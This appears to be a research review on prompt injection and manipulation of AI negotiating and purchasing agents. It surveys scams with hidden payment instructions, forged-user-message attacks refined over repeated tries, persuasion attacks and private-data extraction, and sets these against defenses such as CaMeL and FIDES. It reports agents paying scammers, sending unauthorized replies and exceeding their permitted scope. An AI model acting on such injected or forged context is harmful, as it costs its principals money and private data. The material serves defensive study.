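The best-documented scam became public in July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a fake software documentation page. The page used hidden text to tell visiting agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 license, and it offered payment by card or cryptocurrency. Zscaler gave a test agent a payment tool with no spending limit and ran it on 26 models. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

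The same operator ran at least nine similar sites. One was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had reported in March, so some of the two companies' findings describe the same actor.

None of these reports identifies an agent that lost its principal's money. The scam's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none matched the small sum the page requested. Agents may still have paid by card, which leaves no public record. A Zscaler research director told SC Media that the sums, between $1 and $5, may be kept low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. A rule like the MACH Alliance prototype's, which requires a person to approve payments above $9,100, would not apply to payments this small.

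### What current models resist

Most injected commands now fail against the strongest models. The Decoder reports, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That result is still statistically compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. Anthropic has since released newer models, and its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), includes a section on prompt injection in agentic systems.

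Even a 2% success rate matters to a company that delegates many purchases. If that rate held in negotiations, a buyer whose agent faced 1,000 sellers, each making 15 attempts, would lose control of about 20 deals. Companies may also prefer cheaper models for routine orders, and resistance to hidden instructions varies widely between models.

The success rate of hidden instructions differs between settings. Opus 4.6 resisted every attempt in one environment and failed often in another. Browser tests are therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave over 40 turns with a seller. Safety training, detectors and isolation can all lower the risk, but a buyer should measure how often attacks still succeed when the agent talks with an adversarial seller, including one that never gives an outright command.

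## What separating instructions from data can and cannot protect

Most defenses against hidden instructions try to let a model use outside text as information without following instructions in it, an approach called instruction-data separation. Developers do this by putting a classifier in front of the agent to flag injected text, training the model to discount instructions from outsiders, or building the agent to settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted. Only the last method gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker writes, but a negotiating agent can use it for only part of its work.

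### Classifiers that flag injected text

A classifier is a separate model that reads each incoming message and estimates how likely it is to contain an injection. Its developers can measure how many known attacks it catches, but a buyer can't tell from that how many new ones it would miss. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers who adapted their text got past twelve recent defenses.

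False alarms also keep agents from finishing legitimate work. In *AgentVisor*, Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading text that may contain planted instructions. With no attack under way, an agent completed 85% of its tasks undefended, but only 40% behind a detector built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Under attack, the detector stopped almost every injection, but the agent finished only 10% to 25% of its tasks because each detection ended the run. In a negotiation, a buyer would lose a deal with an honest seller if a false alarm ended the talks.

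### Training models to discount outside instructions

Developers can also train a model to continue its principal's task when outside text contains a command. SecAlign, for example, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. This training makes a model less likely to obey such instructions but doesn't rule it out, because the model still reads the principal's words and the counterpart's words in one sequence. A low attack success rate, such as the 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, applies only to the attacks tested.

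A model may also recognize an injection and follow it anyway. Ying and colleagues found that agents based on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often identify injections when asked directly, but agents still acted on malicious instructions while using tools.

### Emails that claim authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested classifiers and safety training on messages that contain no obvious injection in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026). They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails to a user whose AI assistant can send replies. The emails in each pair differ by one clause. In one pair about a contract, the first email says company policy has already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, and the second says an automated reply would be fine.

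The researchers combined each email with two kinds of user request. A restrictive request asks only for a summary, so the assistant should send nothing. A permissive request asks the assistant to reply.

| Model and user's request | Replies sent to neutral emails | Replies sent to emails asserting authority |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, summary only | 49.8% | 54.0% |
| SecAlign 70B, summary only | 85.1% | 88.2% |
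| Llama 3.3 70B, reply requested | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign 70B, reply requested | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The safety-trained model sent unauthorized replies far more often than the model it came from. The false claim of authority explains little of this difference, since it raised each model's rate by only three or four percentage points. Both models mostly failed to account for the user having asked only for a summary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign may have learned to resist the wording of typical injections, or that its training may have conflicted with a system prompt that allowed sending when appropriate.

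SecAlign was also worse at reporting attacks. The researchers gave both models 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, and asked them to summarize the emails and warn about anything suspicious. Neither model sent a reply, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. These results come from one safety-trained model and its base, and newer models can do much better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorized reply in only about one of 150 sampled scenarios, before the researchers began adapting the emails to it.

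Two classifiers from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely distinguish the emails that asserted authority from the neutral versions. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a classifier rates a random email asserting authority as more suspicious than a random neutral one. The test was difficult because the classifiers saw only the email, and whether a reply is authorized depends on what the user said. But a seller can exploit the same gap by writing that the buyer's purchasing director has approved $99. That sentence contains no command, and its wording doesn't show whether it is true.

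### Plans that outside text cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it handles a request:

1. A privileged model reads the principal's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program sets out which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
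2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an outside message, it calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a price or an address.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

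In one sample program, the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a note about a meeting. Someone who plants text in the channel cannot add a step to the program because, as *SPA* (2026) explains, the privileged model never sees the values the program produces while running. But the planted text can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and then only the policy in step 5 can keep the note from going to a stranger.

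*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system built at Microsoft. Information-flow control labels every piece of data and keeps the labels attached as the agent copies and combines it. In FIDES, the labels record whether the data is trusted and who may read it. Anything the agent derives partly from untrusted data is also labeled untrusted.

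FIDES plans one step at a time. When a tool returns untrusted text, the system stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarize it, without reading the text. It can also open the variable, but from then on the planning model's context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that a CaMeL plan has no option to open a variable this way, because it cannot depend on what the tools return.

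Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. But when nobody was attacking, FIDES completed only 52.5% of the banking tasks, while the ordinary agent without policies completed 98.8%. Many of the lost tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, used the system's tools better and completed more tasks.

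CaMeL has a similar drawback. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran it on the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, and turning the policies on reduced its completion rate from 66.7% to 37.5%. They also found gaps in its tracking. For example, when a program inserted an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL treated the value as trusted from then on. The guarantee therefore depends on correct software as well as a sound design. Microsoft (2026) added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May, but only as an experimental feature.

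### Noninterference and endorsement

The strongest guarantee of this kind is noninterference, the property that untrusted input cannot affect trusted actions. Let A(t, u) stand for the protected actions that an agent takes when its trusted input is t and its untrusted input is u. Noninterference requires that

A(t, u) = A(t, u′) for every t and every pair u and u′.

In the 1,000-unit deal, t is the buyer's instructions and u is the seller's message. If offers and acceptances are protected actions, the buyer's agent must make the same ones whether the seller asks for $85 or $110.

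Noninterference can also protect secrets by requiring that nothing an outsider sees depends on them. The buyer's offers would then have to be the same whether its limit was $100 or $85. Dongol considers this too strong for useful agents, since even an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. FIDES uses a weaker property called explicit secrecy, which blocks the direct copying of secret data to people who aren't allowed to read it. An observer may still learn something by seeing which tools the agent calls.

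Endorsement relabels an untrusted value as trusted, and is the deliberate exception to noninterference. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a quarantined model to sort an email into one of a few fixed categories. The agent endorses the category and uses it as the subject line of its reply. Whoever wrote the email can influence which category the agent picks, but cannot write the subject line. With n categories, that influence is at most log₂ n bits, or 3 bits for eight categories. FIDES can make a similar exception for yes-or-no answers.

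To be useful, agents must sometimes endorse untrusted data, which means treating it as trusted. Garby and colleagues built an agent that enforces information-flow rules throughout, and they proved that endorsing untrusted data cannot expose secrets. With Qwen3.7-plus, the agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs when it could endorse data and 30 when it could not. It decided what to endorse before it read any outside text, and across three models it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks.

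### The 1,000-unit purchase in a separated system

A fixed-price order works well in such a system. Suppose the buyer already has a contract for the part at $90 a unit and tells its agent to order 1,000. The privileged model writes a program that sends the order and uses the quarantined model to check whether the seller's reply confirms it, returning only yes or no. The program pays $90,000 to the account in the buyer's own records if the answer is yes and alerts the purchasing manager if it is no. The seller can fill its reply with hidden instructions, but it controls only the yes-or-no answer, so it cannot raise the price, change the account or add a second order.

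Separating instructions from data does not suit open bargaining. The seller might ask for $110, blame the cost of materials, and offer $91 if the buyer takes 1,200 units. A good reply depends on all of this, but CaMeL's privileged model has to write the plan before the message arrives. A FIDES agent could read the message, but if the policy treats offers as consequential, it will then block the agent's next offer. The buyer could exempt offers from the policy, but the seller's text could then influence every offer.

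Mathematical guarantees have the same problem. Dongol proved that a monitor can stop injected tool calls from leaking anything beyond what the plan would have revealed. Before the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor must permanently remove every tool that an injection could call. An agent that loses its sending tool this way cannot answer the message it has just read. The proofs also do not cover agents whose model chooses every action, because those agents have no fixed plan to protect.

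One fix is to write the bargaining into the plan as a rule. The buyer's program could open at $84, go up by $2 each time the seller comes down, stop at $98, and accept any price at or below its own next offer. Only the price in the seller's text would then affect the bargaining. But the program could not consider the offer of 1,200 units, and a seller that worked out the rule could lower its price a cent at a time until it got $98, leaving the buyer with $2,000 of the $20,000.

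A plan with more branches could respond to more situations. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tested such plans with agents that operate ordinary computer screens. Their privileged model had to anticipate events such as a cookie notice appearing, so its plans averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. Even so, the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models that could look at the screen before each step. A branching plan is still a preset rule, and a seller's possible arguments are probably harder to list in advance than the states of a web page.

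Other repairs endorse part of what the seller writes. The quarantined model could report the seller's price along with one of eight categories, such as "final offer" or "volume discount". Over ten messages, the categories alone would give the seller up to 30 bits of influence, enough to choose among about a billion sequences. Limiting the bits does not limit the loss, because a single false "final offer" label could lead the agent to accept a price of $97 when it could have got $90. Some systems extend the use of categories by converting each message into checked fields.

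A person can also do the endorsing. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten tasks, which the user can endorse once instead of approving each task separately. This wouldn't reduce approvals in a negotiation, because every message from the seller is new, and endorsing one would let its text direct the agent. The buyer's manager could instead approve each offer. Dongol shows that the manager should approve the exact offer and not just the use of the sending tool, since an injected call could use up a general approval first and send private data. But approving every offer in a 40-turn negotiation would mean the manager does much of the negotiating.

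Finally, the buyer can let its agent read everything and have a second model check what it does. The auditor in AgentVisor never receives the raw outside text. It compares each proposed tool call with the principal's request and a brief record of earlier steps, and flags the call if it serves a new goal or goes to the wrong recipient. Ying and colleagues report that with this auditor, hand-written injections succeeded 0.65% of the time and the agent completed nearly as many tasks as before. They did not test attacks refined by automated optimization. In a negotiation, the auditor could stop a payment to a stranger. But if the buyer's instruction was to pay up to $100, the auditor would probably let the agent accept $99, however the seller had persuaded it to agree to that price.

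### A false value in an untouched plan

Foerster and colleagues distinguish control-flow integrity from data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that only the planner decides which actions can run, in what order and under what conditions. Data-flow security means that an attacker cannot corrupt the values that the actions use or that determine which branch runs. Separating the two models guarantees only control-flow integrity. In one of the researchers' attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The attack added nothing to the agent's plan, which already included a step for dealing with such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site.

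A seller can do the same with a false document. Suppose the buyer's program orders the parts at $90 if the seller's certificate shows that they passed a safety test. The seller sends a forged certificate, the quarantined model correctly extracts the result "passed", and the program places the order. The buyer pays for parts that may be unsafe, even though every step ran as planned. The system's label shows that the result came from the seller, but not whether it is true.

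A stricter policy could bar the agent from acting on anything that only the seller has asserted, but the agent would then also reject genuine certificates. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this objection with an email whose sender requests a travel refund and says that the department head has approved it. An agent that ignores all such claims will hold up refunds that the department head did approve, and no fixed rule can separate true claims from false ones that look identical.

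Hidden text can also make the quarantined model misread a genuine document. The model might report a price of $90 when the seller's terms say $105. If the program then accepts "the seller's offer", the buyer may owe $105 a unit. If the program instead sends its own order for 1,000 units at $90, the seller must accept or refuse that price. The program should always state the terms it is agreeing to, using values it has checked against the principal's limits.

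### Where separation is worth keeping

Separation is still worth using despite these weaknesses because it stops the crudest attacks. Anyone can copy these attacks, they work without any knowledge of the deal, and they can do the most damage. An instruction that redirects the payment could cost the buyer the whole $90,000, while bad bargaining within the $100 limit costs it at most $10,000 compared with an even split. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also accept that separation is justified for simple uses.

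A buyer can keep the strict architecture for most of the transaction and let a model read the seller's messages only during the bargaining.

| Part of the purchase | What the seller's text may influence | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and checking suppliers | The details in its own listing | A fixed plan, with credential checks that the seller cannot skip |
| Bargaining | The next offer, within set limits | A safety-trained model whose only tool sends offers |
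| Accepting a deal | Whether the seller agrees to the stated terms | A fixed plan that states the price and quantity |
| Payment | Nothing about the amount or the account | A fixed plan that uses the agreed price and the buyer's own records |
| Internal files and other negotiations | Nothing | No access for the bargaining model |
| Claims about quality | Nothing until another source confirms them | Outside checks, because separation cannot detect a lie |

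Classifiers and safety training are most useful in the bargaining row, where a fixed plan cannot help. Because false alarms are common, a classifier's warning should prompt a closer look at the message, not end the talks. The buyer should also test a safety-trained model on requests that exceed its authority, because SecAlign resisted ordinary injections but still sent replies that nobody had asked for.

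The bargaining model also needs some information about what the buyer is willing to pay. Even with no access to other files or tools, it can reveal that information in its answers to the seller.

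## Why no fixed rule stops every false context

When a seller claims that the purchasing director has approved $99, whether an agent should act on the claim depends on facts outside the message. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of prompt injection attacks, gives the example of an email asking for details of a company's stock-market listing. The same email may be a proper request from a colleague but an attack from a stranger.

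Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, to work out which facts matter. They argue that an agent cannot always establish those facts, so under any policy it will either act on some false claims or reject some true ones.

### The five parameters of contextual integrity

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why surveillance in public places can violate privacy. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) defines privacy as the flow of information in ways that fit the norms of its setting, such as health care or commerce, rather than as secrecy.

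*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five parameters that fully describe a flow: the sender, the receiver, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or legal requirement. A patient may give a doctor a medical history in confidence. If the doctor sells it to an advertiser, the subject and the information stay the same, but the sender, receiver and condition change, and the flow breaks the norm.

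Established norms can also be wrong. Nissenbaum presumes they are sound but would let people overturn them after asking whose interests a flow of information serves, which ethical and political values it affects, and whether it advances the purposes of its setting. Developers often skip this step. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine works that applied her theory to language models and found that eight had replaced its idea of privacy with a narrower one, such as sharing as little data as possible. A buyer's agent that shared only what the current order required would never give a trusted supplier a sales forecast in confidence, though both companies might benefit. The theory also concerns information about people, so its moral force applies less well to a company's price limit than its structure does.

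### From disclosures to actions

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the five parameters to what an agent does as well as what it reveals. Before the agent sends a reply or pays a deposit, it has to identify the parameters and judge whether the action fits the norms, separately from any other requests in the same message. The table adapts their examples, in which a user's assistant arranges travel or insurance with another company's agent.

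| Parameter | What the assistant has to establish | How the other agent can misstate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request | Claims to relay a demand from an insurance partner that may not exist |
| Receiver | Who will get the data or money | Directs a deposit to a "payments partner" that is really a different company |
| Subject | Whom the action affects | Adds the user's spouse to a policy as co-signatory without the spouse's consent |
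| Information type | What the user is revealing or agreeing to | Describes a non-refundable deposit as a non-binding hold |
| Transmission principle | What condition permits the action | Cites a standard local procedure that the assistant cannot confirm |

Ordinary injections fit the same pattern. An attacker who fakes a system message misstates the sender, and one who tells the agent to ignore earlier instructions claims authority they lack. An attacker can also leave all five parameters accurate and try to sway the agent's judgment, for example by writing that an important client has been waiting since Monday and may leave. If that is true, a quick reply probably serves the user.

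Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect more attacks of these kinds as models learn to resist cruder ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks already resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretexts. Detecting such an attack is as hard for a filter as detecting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

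### Two cases that look the same

Suppose a seller writes that the buyer's finance director has agreed to pay a $50,000 deposit today in return for $2 off each of the 1,000 units. The director is on a flight, and the discount ends in an hour. If the director did agree, paying saves the buyer $2,000. If the agreement was invented, the seller keeps the deposit and delivers nothing.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof applies to this case if four premises hold:

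1. The agent acts only on what it observes. When the true state of the world is w, it observes O(w) = (z(w), u(w)), where z is the evidence it has verified and u is the information it has not. Together these include the conversation, the agent's memory and the results of its tools.
2. Some relevant claims remain unverified when the agent has to decide. The director's approval is part of u.
3. An attacker can produce the same u as an honest seller without contradicting z. There is then a legitimate state w⁺ and an attack state w⁻ for which O(w⁺) = O(w⁻).
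4. The action is appropriate in w⁺ and inappropriate in w⁻.

Let p be the probability that the agent pays after this observation. The agent sees the same thing in both states, so p is the same in both. In the attack, the agent errs by paying, which happens with probability p. In the legitimate case, it errs by refusing, which happens with probability 1 − p. The two error probabilities add up to 1:

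p + (1 − p) = 1

At least one of the two failure probabilities must therefore be 1/2 or more. A fixed rule sets p at either 0 or 1, so it is certain to fail in one of the two cases. A more intelligent model faces the same trade-off, because nothing it has observed distinguishes the cases.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to software that rewrites prompts before a model reads them. Under certain mathematical conditions, such software cannot make every output safe if it treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Unlike Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, which covers any method of deciding, this one does not cover filters that reject messages outright.

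### What each mistake costs

The theorem counts the two mistakes equally, but in the deposit example one costs 25 times as much as the other. Let q be the chance that the seller's claim is false, given everything the agent has seen. The expected value of paying, in dollars, is

2,000 × (1 − q) − 50,000 × q = 2,000 − 52,000q.

This is positive only if q is below 2,000/52,000, or about 3.8%. If 1% of such claims are false, an agent that acts on 1,000 of them can expect to gain $1.48 million. If 5% are false, it can expect to lose $600,000. Paying only a random share of the claims doesn't help, because it just shrinks the expected gain or loss in proportion.

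The agent rarely knows q, and q can change. If buyers' agents start paying deposits because of such claims, dishonest sellers have a reason to make more of them.

### When the buyer can avoid the dilemma

The theorem does not show that every deployment contains two cases like these. A buyer can often make one of the premises fail or limit the harm from a mistake.

The simplest way is to decide that a seller's word never authorizes a payment. Paying on that basis is then wrong whether or not the director agreed, so the fourth premise fails. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested a similar rule on agents that operate web browsers. The user had asked only for a summary, but the page contained text meant to make the agent approve access to the user's account. A gate outside the model compared each approval with the user's task and rejected all 70 attack runs, because the task didn't specify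 anything to approve. In the deposit example, the director would record the approval in the buyer's own system, and the rule would cost the buyer $2,000 only when the director forgot to do so.

The rule works only while the software can tell the principal's words from everyone else's. Agents often replace long histories with summaries to save space. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) shows that a summary can put an attacker's text where a permission check looks for the user's own request. Its remedy lets only the user's own words change a payee the user has named.

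Verification moves a claim from u to z, so the second premise fails. Suppose a call to the director's office would show whether the claim is true, at a cost of $50 in staff time. If q is 3%, checking first is worth $1,890 on average, while paying unchecked is worth $440. Paying unchecked is better only if q is below 0.1%. Even if the $2,000 discount lapses during the call, the buyer loses only that $2,000 and the $50 cost of the call.

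Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian doubt that verification can remove the problem entirely, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. Their proof that the trade-off persists assumes that every available set of checks leaves at least one ambiguous pair. That assumption is plausible for an assistant that handles all of someone's email. But a purchasing agent takes only a few kinds of consequential action, and a buyer can arrange a check for each.

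A buyer can weaken the third premise by making honesty expensive to imitate, for example by requiring a bond that a dishonest seller would forfeit. Without such a cost, imitation can be easy. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that forge data fields an agent normally trusts, rather than injecting instructions. These attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against agents using GPT-5.2. The classifier Prompt Guard 2 detected none of the 108 forgeries, though it caught 34.9% of injected instructions.

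Making actions reversible leaves all four premises in place but reduces the loss. If the buyer could recover 90% of a deposit paid by mistake, it would lose $5,000 instead of $50,000, and paying would be worthwhile whenever q was below about 29%.

Many current defenses also make mistakes that the theorem does not make unavoidable. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and tested it against seven defenses on 13 benchmarks. The defenses that kept agents useful were easy to break, and the ones that stopped more attacks also blocked harmless text. Part of this trade-off is avoidable. *ARGUS* (2026) introduces a defense that checks whether the information an agent has read supports its decision. Against attacks written to look relevant to the task, this defense balanced security and usefulness better than the other defenses tested.

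### Attacks revised after each reply

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how easily an attacker can find a false context that works. The target was the email assistant from the paired-email experiment, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its user had not authorized any reply, and another instance of Sonnet 4.6 wrote emails meant to make the assistant send one. After each failure, a judge model explained what had gone wrong and the attacker tried again. For each of 150 scenarios, the attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 attempts.

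The attacker succeeded in 145 scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4% of those. The researchers then sent the best emails unchanged to other models.

| Assistant's model | Replies to the original emails | Replies to emails refined against Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.7% | 92.6% |

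The most common tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one scenario, the assistant first refused because it recognized that the claim of authorization came from someone other than the user. When the attacker put a similar claim into a forged user message, the assistant offered to reply but waited for permission. The attacker then tried a vaguer authorization, which the assistant judged too weak for a formal audit record. The next forgery described the exact kind of confirmation requested, and the assistant sent it.

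The setup favored the attacker, which could read the assistant's system prompt, and that prompt told the assistant to send appropriate replies without asking the user first. A fixed rule against sending replies during a summary task would have blocked every attack. The experiment shows how badly a model can misjudge a forged context, but it does not show that the mistake was unavoidable. A buyer facing the same tactic could also search its sent mail for the quoted message.

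In a second version, the researchers told the attacker to use only persuasion and not to forge messages or claim prior approval. The attacker argued, for example, that everyone else had confirmed, that delay would hurt the user, or that the reply was a formality. This rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6 but worked 79.0% of the time on GPT-5.2. The researchers treat that figure as exploratory because the attacker sometimes broke the rule against fabrication.

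More recent tests also show that resisting known attacks does not protect a model from an adaptive attacker. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that attacks carried over from a public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had teams of AI agents search for new attacks while sharing notes and their best results. The targets were four versions of Gemini, without the safeguards that normally surround the model, and several models with downloadable weights. The strongest attackers could reliably make even the most robust of these models call a tool unrelated to the user's task. All the targets were less resistant to more capable attackers.

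### Permission that spreads to other requests

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user lets an assistant handle one kind of request from a particular person. For example, a finance director might let it pull reports for a colleague, who later asks it to approve an expense. The assistant should check with the director first. In some runs, it had already handled one to ten permitted requests from the same person, and in others it had handled none.

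In another 100 scenarios, a colleague forwards an outsider's email and makes two requests. One is to do a permitted internal task, such as updating a case file. The other is to send the outsider a message that the principal has not approved, such as one accepting a contract clause. The researchers ran these scenarios with and without an explicit statement that outside messages needed the principal's approval.

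| Model | Out-of-scope requests carried out, without history | Same, with history | Unapproved outside messages sent, without a stated limit | Same, with a stated limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.9% | 7.0% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.2% | 24.5% | 34% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.2% | 24.2% | Not reported | Not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | 65% | 12% |

History helped Sonnet 4.6 much more than the other two models. The assistants still carried out 93% to 94% of permitted requests, so history did not simply make them cautious. Some of the errors are debatable. In one scenario, an assistant that could create tasks and change their status was supposed to ask before changing a task's priority. All the earlier requests were honest, but a seller could make a series of reasonable requests to stretch the agent's idea of what it may do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian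 raise this risk but did not test it here.

In the 1,000-unit deal, a seller might ask the buyer's agent to confirm a delivery date and accept a shorter warranty in the same message. An easy precaution, based on the table, is to tell the agent exactly which commitments need approval. But an agent can still do harm through actions it is allowed to take. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) reports such a case among competing agents, where a monitor checking delegated authority missed the harm because it came through an authorized action.

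## How counterparts learn a principal's private constraints, and how to withhold them

A seller can profit from the buyer's agent without giving it any instructions. In the 1,000-unit deal, a seller that learns of the buyer's $100 per-unit limit can hold out for $99 instead of settling at $90. That costs the buyer an extra $9,000, and the contract looks normal because $99 is within the limit.

| How the seller learns the limit | Example | What it learns |
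|---|---|---|
| The agent states it | "Our budget is $100 a unit." | The limit itself |
| The seller infers it from what the agent says | "Anything over $95 needs the finance director's approval, and our line stops on the 14th." | The limit is probably above $95, and the buyer is short of time |
| The seller infers it from the agent's offers and refusals | The agent agrees to $100 and refuses $102 | The limit is between $100 and $102 |

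Ordinary negotiating agents look for all three kinds of evidence. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating models, instructs the buyer's agent to infer the seller's reservation price and urgency from its offers, timing and messages.

### When knowing the limit pays

The $9,000 loss assumes a seller that can exploit its advantage. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Two copies of the same model bargained over one item, each trying to maximize its own gain. In one condition, the agents knew only that a profitable deal existed. In another, both knew the seller's exact cost and the buyer's exact value.

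In the shortest version, one agent named a price and the other accepted or rejected it. GPT-5.1 sellers that named the price won 68.8% of the gains when they knew only that a deal existed, and 97.3% when they knew the exact figures. In the 1,000-unit deal, those shares meant prices of $93.76 and $99.46.

In another version, closer to a leak, only the seller saw the exact figures. When the seller named the price, its average gain was higher for all ten models than when both sides knew only that a deal existed. When the buyer named the price, the seller could only accept or refuse, so it had little use for the buyer's limit, and its gain stayed the same or fell for nine of the ten models.

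With six messages and exact figures on both sides, the split of the gains depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 agents divided them almost evenly, while Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% when they opened the bargaining. A buyer can't choose the seller's model, so it should plan for a seller that insists on $99.

### What agents reveal in conversation

Telling an agent to keep a secret helps only a little. *MAGPIE* (2025) compared negotiating agents that were told which facts were private with agents that had to work it out. The explicit instruction lowered the share of private facts they leaked by 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent with no added protection kept private information private only 35.5% of the time. Every defense in that study helped against ordinary attackers but weakened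 against attackers that planned a strategy.

*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) is the most detailed test of agents drawing facts out of each other. An assistant plans a trip, a home purchase or an insurance package with an outside service agent, which may be malicious. Each of the 12 invented users, four per domain, has emails, bank records, a medical history and a calendar. The outside agent chooses from 158 to 184 options per domain and works its attacks into otherwise useful conversation. Of the 864 attacks, 611 seek private information and 253 try to make the assistant act against its user's wishes.

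The benchmark sorts the private information into three tiers:

- Unrelated facts have nothing to do with the task, such as a father's employer when the user is buying a home.
- Related but private facts concern the same subject, but the other side doesn't need them. A couple's plans for having children may explain why they want a larger home, for example.
- Related and useful facts help with the task, but the assistant should share them only in general terms. It can say that the couple needs two or three bedrooms without forwarding the email that explains why.

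The table gives the results for travel planning, the only domain in which the researchers tested all seven models.

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded | Share of the plan completed during privacy attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Grok 3 | 68.0% | 42.9% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2% | 32.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.8% | 4.4% | 95.2% |
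| o3-mini | 53.4% | 17.7% | 75.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 32.5% | 2.2% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.6% | 19.0% | 83.1% |

Over all three domains, security attacks succeeded against GPT-5 60.4% of the time and against Claude Sonnet 4 only 10.7% of the time.

More capable models often leaked more. Gomaa and colleagues think this is because a good plan uses details from the user's files, and an assistant that is better at finding and using them also shares more of them. Claude Haiku 3.5 leaked little but left a third of the plan unfinished. The connection is loose, though, since Grok 3 completed slightly more of the plan than GPT-5 and leaked 20 points less, so a model can do the job well without answering every question.

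Agents were also more likely to leak facts that were relevant to the task. When Claude Sonnet 4 arranged insurance, attacks succeeded for 94.1% of the related and useful facts, 83.2% of the related but private ones and 57.7% of the unrelated ones. Attacks seeking health information succeeded 96.2% of the time in insurance but only 50.0% in real estate, where a question about health is harder to justify.

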